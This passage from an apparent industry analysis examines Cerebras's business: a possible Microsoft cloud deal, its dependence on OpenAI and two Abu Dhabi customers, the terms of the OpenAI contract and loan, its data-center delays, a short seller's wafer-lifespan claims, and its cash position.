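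It's unclear whether Microsoft has the right to do so, because permission to sell a model doesn't necessarily include the version OpenAI has adapted for another company's hardware. Microsoft isn't limited to running OpenAI models on GPUs, though, since it already runs them on Maia 200, a chip it designed.

OpenAI also needs Cerebras's machines. ServerNews reports that Cerebras doesn't have enough capacity for a full launch of OpenAI's fast mode, even though it could technically run the newer Astra model as well. OpenAI could probably have used any capacity that Microsoft gets before Cerebras opens more data centers.

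Microsoft may find it easier to start with its own models. Millions of developers have used its MAI-Code-1-Flash model in GitHub Copilot, and Microsoft says the model is comparable in quality to GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks in Excel, at a much lower cost. Microsoft wouldn't need OpenAI's permission to run it on Cerebras. If the model is as small as the word "Flash" suggests, it would also need far fewer wafers than Sol. Nothing public connects the model to the Cerebras deal.

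### Maia, Nvidia and AMD

Microsoft's own chips are the main reason to doubt that it will buy a lot of computing from Cerebras. *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Maia 200 chip already runs Copilot, and that Microsoft planned to run GitHub Copilot and Foundry on it too by the end of 2026. Cerebras would be most useful for those products. Microsoft says Maia 200 delivers 30% better performance per dollar than the newest of the other hardware it uses.

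Microsoft announced the next version, Maia 300, on October 12, the same month it signed with Cerebras. Microsoft plans to start installing the chips in 2027 and eventually deploy several gigawatts of them as the main inference system for its own products. A rack of 96 Maia 300 chips draws up to 167 kilowatts, so one gigawatt would power about 6,000 racks, or roughly 575,000 chips, not counting the power needed to cool the building. Peddie notes that Microsoft hasn't said what share of its AI work Maia will do.

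Maia 300 should be fast by the standards of ordinary AI chips, but probably not as fast as Cerebras for a single user. It reads 18,000 gigabytes per second from memory. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which takes up 140 gigabytes, that limits one chip to about 129 tokens per second, compared with 57 for Nvidia's GB300 and 157 for its newer Rubin. Splitting the model among eight Maia 300 chips raises the limit to about 1,030, before counting the time they spend exchanging data. Cerebras reached 2,100 in a test two years ago.

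Microsoft promotes Maia 300 mainly on efficiency, claiming 40% more tokens per megawatt than GPU systems. Practitioners have questioned that claim, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026). Even if the figure is right, it is a measure of total output and a poor guide to how long each user waits. Microsoft could therefore use Maia for most requests and Cerebras for the few where speed is worth a higher price.

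Microsoft designed Maia 300 to handle both prefill and decode, with the intermediate results moving between Maia chips over a single network. Amazon will leave decode to Cerebras, but the design of Maia 300 doesn't suggest that Microsoft plans to depend on Cerebras in the same way.

Microsoft might also want Cerebras as a bargaining tool against Nvidia, though I can point to no statement by either company that supports this.

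Any such leverage would be limited, because Microsoft already has its own Maia chips and buys from AMD. In July it said it would be among the first cloud companies to install both AMD's Helios racks and Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems.

Cerebras would give Microsoft more leverage in fast decode, where it has fewer choices. Nvidia paid $20 billion for technology of this kind, while AMD formed a partnership with Cerebras (Amir, 2026, *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode*). Microsoft is already buying the Helios racks that AMD wants to pair with Cerebras wafers, so it could add Cerebras machines beside them, but it has announced no plan to do so.

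### Would Microsoft make a large commitment?

Microsoft could easily afford a trial. At the price per megawatt that OpenAI agreed to, a 50-megawatt contract would cost about $1.3 billion over its life, less than three days of Microsoft's capital spending in 2026. Cerebras expects less than $1.3 billion in revenue in 2026, so a purchase that Microsoft considers a trial could be a major contract for Cerebras.

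Competition is another reason to buy more than a nominal amount. Amazon and Oracle both plan to offer Cerebras's service in 2027, and Microsoft advertises Foundry as having the broadest choice of models in the cloud. If programmers come to expect very fast coding agents, Microsoft will want to offer them too. But it could match its rivals' offerings with a fairly small number of machines and order more if customers used them.

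Microsoft also prefers equipment it can use for many purposes. In October 2025 its executives told analysts they were prioritizing "fungible" data center assets, which can serve Microsoft's own products, outside customers and research, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. GPUs fit that description well. A Cerebras machine is most useful for generating answers quickly, and Microsoft would have trouble finding other uses for thousands of them if demand for speed proved weak.

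Hood added in July that Microsoft can slow its chip purchases if demand falls, because chips take less time to obtain than buildings. A long contract with a guaranteed minimum payment would reduce that flexibility. A one- or two-year rental would preserve it and give Microsoft time to see how well Maia 300 works.

Demand for expensive, fast answers is uncertain outside coding. Nadella told analysts in October that customers were focusing more on managing their costs, Millward reports, and Hood expected usage-based pricing to spread more slowly among other customers than among programmers.

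This evidence best fits a contract of a few megawatts to a few tens of megawatts, mainly for coding. Neither company has disclosed the size, so this is a guess based on Microsoft's incentives. A much larger contract would make sense if Microsoft had already tested Cerebras machines privately and found that customers would pay for the speed.

### What "cloud deal" could mean

Cerebras has similar agreements with smaller cloud companies. Gimlet, for example, offers Cerebras chips alongside GPUs in its cloud and plans to deploy 100 megawatts of Cerebras-powered capacity, according to *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (Lagonsin, 2026). Microsoft's deal could take several forms, which later disclosures should help distinguish.

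| Arrangement | What Cerebras would report | What Microsoft would report or offer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft rents machines in Cerebras's data centers | Cloud revenue that rises as the machines start work; a larger backlog if Microsoft guaranteed payments | Mostly operating costs; perhaps faster Copilot products with no mention of Cerebras |
| Microsoft buys machines and hosts them in Azure | A jump in hardware revenue on delivery | Capital spending; possibly a new type of machine for Azure customers to rent |
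| Microsoft resells Cerebras's service | Cloud revenue that follows customers' use; little or no backlog without a guaranteed minimum | A fast option in Foundry, probably with Cerebras's name on it |

The arrangements can also overlap. Cerebras could keep ownership of machines that sit in Azure data centers and charge Microsoft for using them. Cerebras's cloud revenue would then rise without a matching rise in rent and electricity costs, so its cloud margin should improve.

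Cerebras's accounts will be more informative than Microsoft's. A $100 million order would exceed Cerebras's entire hardware revenue for the third quarter of 2026, but it would be only about 0.2% of Microsoft's current quarterly capital spending.

Customers may see evidence that Microsoft is using Cerebras before investors do. If a large model in Foundry or GitHub Copilot began generating 750 tokens per second in early 2027, it would most likely be running on Cerebras or Nvidia's fast-inference products rather than ordinary GPUs.

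## How far does Cerebras depend on a few buyers?

Three customers provided 79% of Cerebras's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI accounted for 38%, OpenAI for 34% and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 for 7%, according to Cerebras's quarterly filing. A year earlier, MBZUAI and G42 had provided 84%. Their combined share has fallen mainly because OpenAI's has grown, and OpenAI's share will probably be much larger in 2027.

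### Who pays Cerebras

The table converts each customer's share into dollars of GAAP revenue. Cerebras rounds the percentages, so the latest amounts could be off by about $1 million.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Full year 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBZUAI | 70% ($95 million) | 62% ($316 million) | 63% ($122 million) | 38% ($80 million) |
| G42 | 14% ($19 million) | 24% ($122 million) | 11% ($21 million) | 7% ($15 million) |
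| OpenAI | – | – | 9% ($17 million) | 34% ($72 million) |
| Everyone else | 16% ($22 million) | 14% ($71 million) | 17% ($33 million) | 21% ($44 million) |
| Total | $135.7 million | $510.0 million | $193.4 million | $210.8 million |

Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* puts the two Abu Dhabi customers' combined share for 2025 at about 86%, and PolicyRisk, a website that collects risk disclosures from company filings, puts G42's share at 24%. Cerebras calls its two largest customers only A and B in its filing for the first quarter of 2026. Customer A is almost certainly MBZUAI, because each accounted for 78% of Cerebras's unpaid customer bills at the end of 2025.

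Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, revenue from customers outside Abu Dhabi rose from about $22 million (16% of the total) to about $116 million (55%). OpenAI, which signed its contract only in December 2025, provided about three quarters of the increase. Revenue from the other customers outside Abu Dhabi doubled to $44 million, which is still small for a company worth about $25 billion.

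OpenAI also accounts for nearly all the recent growth in Cerebras's cloud revenue. Its payments rose by about $55 million between the first and third quarters of 2026, while Cerebras's total cloud revenue rose by $59 million. If all of OpenAI's payments count as cloud revenue, which fits a contract for hosted computing, Cerebras's other cloud customers added only about $4 million. Cerebras has announced many smaller cloud customers, but they haven't yet added much to its sales.

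If MBZUAI and G42 count as one buyer, Cerebras's business was as concentrated in the third quarter of 2025 as if it had 1.4 equal-sized customers. A year later, the equivalent was about 3. This is a standard measure of concentration, calculated by squaring each customer's share, adding up the results and dividing 1 by the total. In April, TechInsights criticized Cerebras for not addressing this risk. That criticism is now partly out of date, though three is still very few.

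### Why count MBZUAI and G42 together?

Cerebras treats its two largest customers, G42 and MBZUAI, as related to each other under accounting rules, and their orders have moved from one to the other. In the first quarter of 2025, G42 provided 64% of revenue and MBZUAI 24%. A year later, G42 provided 11% and MBZUAI 63%. Their combined share fell from 88% to 74%. Counting them separately would make it look as if Cerebras had lost its main customer and found a new one.

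Cerebras's breakdown of revenue by region can also mislead, because it is based on customers' billing addresses. In early 2025 it showed $24.6 million, a quarter of revenue, coming from the Middle East, Europe and Africa. MBZUAI alone spent about that much, and G42 spent roughly $64 million in the same period, so Cerebras apparently billed G42 at a US address. Together, these two Abu Dhabi customers provided almost nine tenths of revenue.

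G42, which works on AI for governments and businesses, provided 87% of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024, and 97% of its hardware revenue. G42 committed to buy $1.43 billion of systems and services from Cerebras, according to Sacra's *Cerebras Revenue Concentrated in G42*. The two companies also built a series of supercomputers together, called Condor Galaxy.

MBZUAI, a university that specializes in AI, spent $316 million with Cerebras in 2025. That is a remarkable sum for a university to pay one computer supplier, and the machines may well serve Abu Dhabi's wider AI program in addition to campus research. In the third quarter of 2026, MBZUAI spent about $80 million with Cerebras. At least $10 million of that must have gone on cloud or other services, because Cerebras's total hardware revenue that quarter was $68.9 million.

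MBZUAI owed Cerebras roughly $39 million, or 78% of the company's approximately $50 million in unpaid bills. PolicyRisk rates that share as a high risk, but Cerebras was holding $354 million of customers' deposits at the time. An unpaid bill from MBZUAI would hurt Cerebras much less than losing its future orders.

### How a customer delayed the stock-market listing

G42 is an investor in Cerebras as well as a customer, so their relationship came under review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that checks foreign investments for national-security risks. The government examined the relationship after Cerebras filed to go public in 2024, according to Hornstein, Roof and Weinberg in *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI*. 7wData reports that the concern was G42's past ties to Huawei, the Chinese technology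 company under US sanctions, and that CFIUS gave its clearance in March 2025.

Cerebras withdrew its filing that October, seven months after the clearance, so the review delayed the listing but can't be the only reason it failed. Cerebras may have needed the listing less by then. The value of its preferred stock, the type of shares its private investors held, rose by about $1.1 billion in 2025, which suggests the company had raised the money privately.

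Cerebras's relationship with G42 also distorted its profits. The company reported a profit of $237.8 million for 2025, but all of it came from a non-cash accounting item connected with G42, according to Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*.

The two Abu Dhabi customers still provide 45% of revenue, and they face the same political risks. If Washington restricted exports of AI hardware to the United Arab Emirates, or Abu Dhabi cut its AI budget, Cerebras could lose orders from both at once.

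### What OpenAI agreed to buy

OpenAI signed a deal with Cerebras in December 2025, and the companies announced it on January 14, 2026. OpenAI must buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity, which Cerebras will host and build in stages through 2028, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). OpenAI can order another 1,250 megawatts for installation by the end of 2030.

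The reported value of OpenAI's deal with Cerebras has doubled since the announcement. In January, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI commits to buying $10B+ worth of AI compute capacity from Cerebras* (2026) cited anonymous sources who put it at more than $10 billion. When Cerebras filed for its listing in April, it put the value at more than $20 billion. The capacity was 750 megawatts both times, so a larger order doesn't explain the difference. The first figure may have been a cautious minimum, or it may have left out some of the services and costs that OpenAI pays for. The companies could also have changed the terms in between.

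Cerebras provides OpenAI with the capacity for three or four years, and OpenAI can extend the term to five. Cerebras expected to earn 39% of its March backlog, or nearly $10 billion, after March 2030. Most of that presumably comes from OpenAI, so Cerebras will rely on OpenAI's finances well into the 2030s.

Cerebras hasn't said exactly how much of its backlog comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's contract is worth at least $20 billion, and Cerebras had barely begun to earn it by March, when the backlog was $25.0 billion, so OpenAI's share was probably about 80%. It could be nearer 70% if the $20 billion doesn't deduct the stock OpenAI receives.

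### The loan and the warrant

OpenAI also lent Cerebras about $1 billion in January 2026 at 6% interest, and OpenAI can waive the interest. Cerebras may spend the money only on building the capacity OpenAI has ordered, and it can repay the loan by providing computing instead of cash.

When Cerebras repays in computing, it records revenue but receives no new cash, because OpenAI has in effect paid in advance. Cerebras had repaid $21.6 million this way by the end of March. It classed another $621 million of the loan as due within a year, which suggests it expected to bill OpenAI for at least that much by March 2027. In the third quarter, revenue from OpenAI was running at less than $300 million a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap fits with Cerebras's late delivery of capacity, for which it owes OpenAI service credits.

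If the agreement ends for any reason other than a breach by OpenAI, OpenAI can demand immediate repayment of the rest of the loan. Cerebras has enough cash to repay it, but it would lose its largest contract at the same time.

OpenAI's warrant covers up to 33,445,026 shares at a thousandth of a cent each, or $334 for all of them. At the closing price of $105.36 on December 4, those shares would be worth about $3.5 billion, equal to around 18% of a $20 billion contract. OpenAI earns the shares in stages:

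- It earned the first 4.5 million by making the loan. Cerebras valued them at $366 million, a generous reward for lending $1 billion.
- It earns more as Cerebras delivers the 750 megawatts.
- Another part depends on either Cerebras's market value or OpenAI's payments reaching a set level.
- The rest depends on the optional 1,250 megawatts. At the end of 2025, Cerebras did not consider it probable that OpenAI would earn these shares.

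The warrant gives OpenAI a reason to want Cerebras to succeed and some reason to keep buying. The incentive to keep buying is weaker for shares it has already earned, because it can exercise that part of the warrant for almost nothing and keep the stock whatever happens to the contract.

### Does the contract limit sales to others?

Cerebras's description of the agreement in the notes to its accounts doesn't mention exclusivity. Cerebras has since reached agreements with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft, so any restriction must allow deals with large cloud companies. A narrower restriction, such as a ban on selling to particular AI laboratories that compete with OpenAI, would be consistent with everything Cerebras has announced.

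OpenAI's order limits Cerebras's other sales in practice. Cerebras is short of data center space, and it has promised OpenAI far more capacity than it has built. If it gives a machine in its own data centers to a new cloud customer, it can't use that machine to catch up on OpenAI's order. Customers that provide their own data centers, as Amazon is doing, avoid most of this conflict, though they still compete with OpenAI for newly made machines.

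### How little the hyperscalers have bought so far

Very little of Cerebras's 2026 revenue comes from Amazon, Oracle or Microsoft. In the third quarter, all customers other than MBZUAI, G42 and OpenAI spent about $44 million combined, including drugmakers, software companies and every other small customer. Cerebras lists any customer that provides at least 10% of its revenue, and no hyperscaler was on the list, so none can have spent more than about $21 million.

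Microsoft and Oracle probably won't contribute revenue before 2027. Amazon could contribute in the fourth quarter if it buys machines before the launch on Bedrock. Cerebras's forecast implies that hardware revenue will be $80 million to $100 million higher that quarter than in the third, but the company hasn't named the buyers. Even if Amazon bought all the extra hardware, it would account for only about a tenth of Cerebras's revenue for the year.

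### How much would they have to buy in 2027?

If Cerebras meets its plan to triple revenue to about $2.85 billion, most of the growth has to come from OpenAI or the hyperscalers. If MBZUAI and G42 keep spending at their third-quarter rate of about $380 million a year, and all the smaller customers double their spending to about $354 million, OpenAI and the hyperscalers have to provide the remaining $2.1 billion.

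| Hyperscalers' purchases in 2027 | OpenAI's share of revenue | Combined share of OpenAI, MBZUAI and G42 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 88% |
| $245 million | 66% | 79% |
| $500 million | 57% | 70% |
| $1 billion | 39% | 52% |

Without the hyperscalers, Cerebras would depend more on a few buyers in 2027 than it does now. By the measure used earlier, it would have the equivalent of fewer than two customers. The hyperscalers would have to spend about $245 million to keep the three largest buyers' combined share at its current 79%. Keeping OpenAI's share at its current 34% would take about $1.15 billion, more than Cerebras expects to earn from all its customers in 2026.

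The $245 million is achievable. OpenAI pays roughly $27 million per megawatt over the life of its contract, or about $6.7 million a year if the contract lasts four years. At that price, $245 million would pay for about 37 megawatts running all year, or about 75 megawatts by December if the machines came online steadily from January. It might be enough for Microsoft and Amazon to each buy a few tens of megawatts.

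These estimates assume that the hyperscalers' purchases are part of the $2.85 billion. If they come on top of it, the amount needed to hold the combined share at 79% rises to about $310 million. OpenAI's share would also fall if Cerebras delivered OpenAI's capacity late, but that would reduce Cerebras's total revenue too.

A large one-time hardware sale could also make 2027 look better than later years. OpenAI's payments should keep rising as more of its capacity opens. When all 750 megawatts are running, a $20 billion contract spread over four years would bring in $5 billion a year, more than five times Cerebras's expected revenue for 2026.

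### Is this normal for the industry?

Cerebras's defenders can point out that only a few companies buy AI computing by the hundreds of megawatts, so a young supplier that wins one of them will have a concentrated customer list. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's GPUs, disclosed before its 2025 stock-market listing that Microsoft had provided 62% of its 2024 revenue. Even at Oracle, a much older and larger company, OpenAI made up roughly half of the backlog, by an S&P estimate reported in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* (Prior, 2026).

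Tom's Hardware says AMD and Nvidia tend to have more diversified sales than Cerebras. Nvidia is less diversified than this suggests, since its two largest direct customers provided 39% of its revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2025. But direct customers can include manufacturers that build servers for several cloud companies, so Nvidia's sales may be less concentrated among end users than among direct customers.

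Cerebras also has a binding commitment from OpenAI, which is better than relying on a large customer that can stop ordering at any time. And big customers help a chipmaker improve. OpenAI has given Cerebras a reason to adapt its machines to the most advanced models, and some of the money to do it.

Still, Cerebras looks more exposed than these companies. OpenAI makes up a larger share of Cerebras's backlog than of Oracle's, and Oracle has a big software business to fall back on. Nvidia can sell to whichever AI company is gaining users. Cerebras has no customer of comparable size to replace OpenAI, and its smaller customers together provide only $44 million a quarter.

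Cerebras's shares fell almost 18% on December 4, the day after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter target. The fall took more than $5 billion off Cerebras's market value and was about twice the shares' gain on the first trading day after the Microsoft announcement. Oracle fell more than 9%, Prior reports. CoreWeave fell more than 11% and AMD 8%, according to CFi.CN's *OpenAI营收不及预期 AI全产业链遭重挫* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Cerebras's shares tend to move more than others on any news, so the comparison may exaggerate how much more it depends on OpenAI.

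OpenAI had just over $130 billion in cash and expected to use about $45 billion in 2026, CFi.CN reports, so it is not about to run out of money. But it has promised to buy $750 billion of computing by 2030, and its revenue is about $50 billion a year and has hardly grown since September. Unless growth resumes or investors provide a lot more money, OpenAI will have to renegotiate some of those commitments.

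The Cerebras contract is less than 3% of the $750 billion. OpenAI could keep the contract even if it cut its other spending heavily, and might want to if customers pay well for fast answers. It could also reduce the contract without much effect on its own plans, but Cerebras would then lose a large part of its expected sales. Suing would be unattractive for Cerebras because OpenAI is also its biggest source of future orders.

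If OpenAI needs less capacity, Cerebras could offer the rest to others, and a shortage of AI computing would help it find buyers. It would have to find them quickly, because it would still owe years of rent. In the first three months of 2026 alone, Cerebras signed data center leases that it can't cancel and that will cost about $2.3 billion over their terms.

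## Can Cerebras deliver the capacity it has sold?

Cerebras can probably deliver most of the capacity it has sold, but later than it promised. It seems able to build enough machines. It plans to have about 700 megawatts of data center capacity, most of it already under contract, but probably fewer than 100 megawatts were running in the third quarter of 2026. The company has fallen behind on OpenAI's order and could lose a small part of it. A short seller claims that the wafers fail after about two years, which is unproven but would badly hurt Cerebras's profits if true.

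### Chips without buildings

Cerebras expects cloud revenue to stay at about $145 million in the fourth quarter because it has nowhere to put more machines. ServerNews reports that the company won't add data center capacity before December, which is too late to earn much in 2026.

Feldman has given much the same explanation since the summer. "Buildings are the limiting factor," he said in June (Dina, 2026, *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites*). Reuters reports that in November he blamed the late deliveries to OpenAI on industry-wide shortages of land and power, and said chip manufacturing wasn't the cause.

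The fourth-quarter forecast supports him. Cerebras expects hardware sales to roughly double while cloud revenue stays flat, which makes sense if it has machines to sell but no powered space of its own.

But Cerebras probably caused some of the delay itself. ServerNews reports that the company took longer than planned to sign data center contracts and get the sites working. Cerebras was new to this work, and Feldman said in August that it had still been on a steep learning curve at the end of 2025, according to Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call* (2026). Its machines also need colder water than Nvidia's, so some buildings that suit GPUs may need extra chillers before Cerebras can use them.

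Cerebras does have one advantage in the search for space. It mainly runs models and doesn't train them, so it can spread its machines over many medium-sized sites instead of needing one with a gigawatt of power.

### How much capacity is running?

In August, Cerebras said it had more than 600 megawatts of capacity live or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. By November the planned total was 700 megawatts, and ServerNews reports that most of it should be online by the middle of 2027. The planned total is less than the 750 megawatts that OpenAI alone has ordered, although OpenAI's deliveries run through 2028.

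Neither figure separates live capacity from capacity that isn't yet running, but revenue allows a rough estimate of what is live. Cerebras's core cloud revenue was running at $580 million a year in the third quarter. At OpenAI's price of about $6.7 million a year per megawatt, that would come from about 87 megawatts. Smaller customers may well pay more per megawatt, in which case fewer megawatts were in use.

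The sites that Feldman listed in August, either operating or under contract, were:

- **United States:** Alabama, Dallas, Denver, Minneapolis, Santa Clara and Stockton
- **Canada:** Manitoba, Montreal, Saskatchewan and Toronto
- **Europe:** Finland, France and Norway

The list omits Cerebras's data center in Oklahoma. More than 75% of the planned capacity will be outside the United States. ServerNews says politics has made data centers harder to build in the United States. New sites in Canada, France and Norway should open in the coming months, and Cerebras is close to a contract for its first South American site, in São Paulo. ServerNews has also reported a 165-megawatt data center in Finland, which would be nearly a quarter of the total.

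Distance shouldn't slow the service much. A signal takes at least 0.06 seconds to travel through optical fiber from New York to Oslo and back. A coding agent that calls the model 20 times would wait a little over a second longer in total.

Cerebras has some room for delay in its 2027 revenue plan. At OpenAI's price, it needs an average of about 320 megawatts running all year to earn the roughly $2.15 billion the plan requires from cloud services. If capacity rises steadily from 90 megawatts in January to 700 at the end of June and then stays there, the average is about 550. If it takes until December to reach 700, the average is still about 395.

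But that assumes Cerebras can bill for every megawatt. If cooling and unfinished halls take up a quarter of the power, the slower schedule gives an average of about 300 billable megawatts, and Cerebras would narrowly miss its target.

### What happens when Cerebras delivers late to OpenAI

The contract divides OpenAI's 750 megawatts into tranches, or portions, and sets out what happens if one is late:

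1. Each tranche has a delivery date.
2. If Cerebras misses the date, it has 30 days to fix the problem, known as a cure period.
3. OpenAI then receives service credits, which reduce its monthly fees. These credits began to accrue on October 1, 2026, before any adjustment for excused delays.
4. Once a delay passes 90 days, either company can cancel the tranche.

Cerebras isn't penalized for an excused delay. Contracts like this often excuse delays caused by events outside the supplier's control. If a late grid connection counts as one of these events, Cerebras may owe much less.

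Less than 5% of OpenAI's commitment could be cancelled in 2026. That is at most 37.5 megawatts, worth about $1 billion over the life of the contract. Neither company had cancelled anything by the November earnings call, according to ServerNews.

Here is how the clause might work for one tranche. The size, dates and credit rate are all invented.

| Date | What happens to a 30-megawatt tranche |
|---|---|
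| September 1 | Cerebras misses the delivery date |
| October 1 | The cure period ends, and credits start at 10% of the tranche's monthly fee |
| November 30 | The delay reaches 90 days, after which either company can cancel |
| December 15 | If neither has cancelled, the machines start work and the credits stop |

At OpenAI's average price, the monthly fee for 30 megawatts would be about $16.7 million. Two and a half months of credits would cost Cerebras about $4.2 million. Cerebras would also receive about $58 million in revenue three and a half months late. If OpenAI cancelled on December 1, Cerebras would lose about $800 million in future revenue.

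The credits matter much less than the right to cancel. OpenAI has to take capacity that arrives on time, but it can cancel a tranche that is more than 90 days late. It might want to do so if its revenue stays below target. But it also has reasons to wait, because it doesn't have enough fast capacity for its own products and it earns more Cerebras shares as the machines arrive.

Cerebras might want to cancel too, for example if it couldn't find a building or could rent the same machines to someone else for more. But canceling would mean giving up business from its most important customer.

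The 5% limit applies only to 2026. Most of the 750 megawatts is presumably due in 2027 and 2028, so if the new sites open several months late, a much larger part of the contract could be open to cancellation.

Feldman argued in August that running prefill on other companies' chips would let Cerebras serve more of its backlog from the same limited space. This should help with customers who pay by the token, but it's less clear that it helps with OpenAI, whose order is measured in megawatts rather than tokens.

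### Can the factories keep up?

TSMC makes the wafers, and the contract manufacturers Flex, Sanmina and Rocket EMS have added production lines for Cerebras. By August the company's manufacturing capacity was four times its level in the first half of 2025, according to Zhitong Finance. Cerebras expects capacity to grow tenfold during 2026 and plans to triple or quadruple it in 2027.

Those multiples are hard to judge without a baseline number of machines, but the number Cerebras needs can be estimated. SemiAnalysis estimates that a CS-4 draws about 130 kilowatts, so filling another 600 megawatts would take about 4,600 of them, containing nearly 14,000 wafers. At an estimated $20,000 each, the bare wafers would cost only about $280 million. Assembling thousands of complicated, liquid-cooled machines is likely to be harder than buying the wafers.

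Cerebras says its design avoids three of the industry's worst shortages:

- **High-bandwidth memory (HBM)**, which GPUs use and the wafer does without.
- **CoWoS**, TSMC's process for packaging a processor and its HBM together.
- **3-nanometer production**, TSMC's more advanced manufacturing process. Cerebras uses the older 5-nanometer process, which is cheaper and less in demand.

Not needing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is an advantage for Cerebras when customers face long waits for GPUs. The advantage is smaller in the combined systems that Cerebras is now promoting, because the AMD or Amazon chips that process the prompts use HBM. An HBM shortage could delay the whole system even if the wafers are ready. Cerebras also relies on TSMC for every wafer and on custom parts for power and cooling, which would be hard to replace quickly.

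The factories also have to change products while they expand. ServerNews reports that Cerebras plans to move from the CS-3 to the CS-4 in the first quarter of 2027 and start producing the CS-5 around the middle of the year. A CS-4 draws about five times as much power as a CS-3, so a data hall prepared for the CS-3 may need new power and cooling equipment.

But the CS-4 could make OpenAI's order cheaper to fill. A megawatt can power about 40 CS-3 wafers but only about 23 of the faster CS-4 wafers. If parts cost about $450,000 per wafer in both systems, the machines for one megawatt would cost about $18 million with the CS-3 and $10.4 million with the CS-4. A delayed site that starts with the CS-4 would at least save Cerebras some money on machines.

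The hardware business's fairly low gross margin might mean that many wafers are faulty. Feldman denied this in November and said the margin was low because Cerebras was expanding production.

### Do the wafers fail after two years?

Culper Research published a report on October 28 claiming that they do. Culper is a short seller, so it makes money if Cerebras's share price falls. The shares fell 5.66% to $112.56 that day, according to *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Investigation* (2026), a notice from Bronstein, Gewirtz & Grossman, a law firm looking for shareholders to represent.

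ServerNews' *Culper Research* (2026) puts the claimed lifespan at 1.4 to 2.3 years, while the law firm puts it at 1.5 to 2.5 years. Cerebras assumes three to five years in its filings.

Culper's argument begins with the connector that lets the wafer and its circuit board expand by different amounts as they heat up. Feldman said in 2018 that Cerebras had invented the connector's material. Culper says it is a 40-year-old product from Paricon Technologies, and cites a Cerebras employee who said an outside supplier provides it. If so, Feldman's account was misleading, but the material could still work.

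Culper also says Cerebras runs meaningless calculations on idle wafers so that they don't cool down and crack. It says an idle CS-3 draws 80% of its peak power, or about 20 kilowatts, and an idle CS-2 draws 70%. The practice is plausible, since repeated heating and cooling strains the joints between materials. Running hot all the time also ages a chip, but that alone doesn't mean the chip will fail in two years.

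Culper says some users told it that their machines had failed sooner than expected. Such reports would be the most direct evidence, but ServerNews doesn't say how many users there were, how many machines failed or which generation the machines were, so it's impossible to tell a general defect from a few bad units.

The last piece of evidence is a change in Cerebras's accounting. According to the law firm, Culper found that Cerebras assumed its data center equipment would last 1.5 to 3 years in early draft filings, but 3 to 5 years in its final IPO documents. There could be a good reason, such as better results from newer machines. But the change raised reported profits just before Cerebras sold shares to the public, and investors are entitled to an explanation.

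Neither ServerNews nor the law firm quotes a reply from Cerebras. The closest thing to a reply came four months before the report, when Feldman told analysts that problems with thermal expansion, power delivery and cooling had been "solved years ago". Another law firm, Levi & Korsinsky, reports that remark in a similar notice, *CBRS SHAREHOLDER INVESTIGATION* (2026). Feldman's November comments about faulty wafers were about manufacturing, not how long machines last in use.

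Cerebras's warranty costs are partial evidence that its machines are not failing more often. The company set aside $8.4 million for warranties in the first half of 2026, or 4.4% of core hardware revenue, down from $9.0 million, or 6.4%, a year earlier. If failures were becoming more common, that percentage should probably have risen.

The check has large gaps, however. Cerebras told regulators in 2024 that its warranties last one to two years, so many of the failures Culper describes would happen after the warranty expired. The figures are management's own estimates, and they don't cover the machines in Cerebras's cloud.

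Culper has raised a reasonable question, but this evidence doesn't answer it. Data on the CS-3 may not answer it for the CS-4 either, because the CS-4 puts nearly twice as much power through each wafer.

### What a shorter life would cost

Companies spread the cost of a machine over the years they expect to use it, which accountants call depreciation. A CS-3 with $450,000 of parts costs $112,500 a year if it lasts four years and $225,000 if it lasts two.

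Cerebras recorded $42.6 million of depreciation and amortization in the first half of 2026. Its core cloud gross profit was $95.5 million on revenue of $207.5 million. The table shows how the margin would change if all the depreciation came from cloud machines and the company had assumed an average life of four years, the middle of its range.

| Average life | Depreciation, first half of 2026 | Core cloud gross margin |
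|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $42.6 million | 46% |
| 3 years | $56.7 million | 39% |
| 2 years | $85.1 million | 26% |

This somewhat overstates the effect, because some of the depreciation is for other equipment. But Cerebras was also renting machines in this period, and rent doesn't appear in depreciation. As Cerebras replaces the rented machines with its own, its margin will depend more on how long its machines last. Its total gross margin was 41% in the third quarter by ServerNews's figures, and it's hard to see how it could reach its 60% target if its machines last only two years.

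Cerebras's costs also depend on which part fails. If it could replace just the wafer and its connector and keep the power supplies, cooling and memory server, a repair would cost much less than $450,000. If it had to replace the whole machine, it would have to buy most of OpenAI's equipment twice, because it has promised to provide the capacity for three or four years. OpenAI wouldn't directly bear that cost, so its willingness to sign is weak evidence of how long the wafers last.

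### Does Cerebras have enough money?

Cerebras held $8.6 billion at the end of June, including $685 million in restricted cash, which it can use only for particular purposes. That left about $7.9 billion.

Cerebras can also borrow up to $850 million under a five-year revolving credit facility, which it arranged with a group of banks to help pay for data centers (Cerebras, 2026). The facility lets Cerebras borrow, repay and borrow again. The agreement closed in April, according to GamesBeat's *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss in first quarter* (2026). The June balance sheet shows no borrowing from the facility, but Cerebras still owed OpenAI $918 million on a separate loan it received in January.

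The money should cover much of the expansion if the new sites use the CS-4. At $10.4 million per megawatt, the machines for another 600 megawatts would cost about $6.2 billion. With the CS-3, they would cost about $10.8 billion, more than Cerebras has. Both figures would be lower if cooling took some of the 600 megawatts, but they exclude rent and the cost of fitting out the buildings. Customers would start paying as each site opened, so Cerebras wouldn't need all the money up front.

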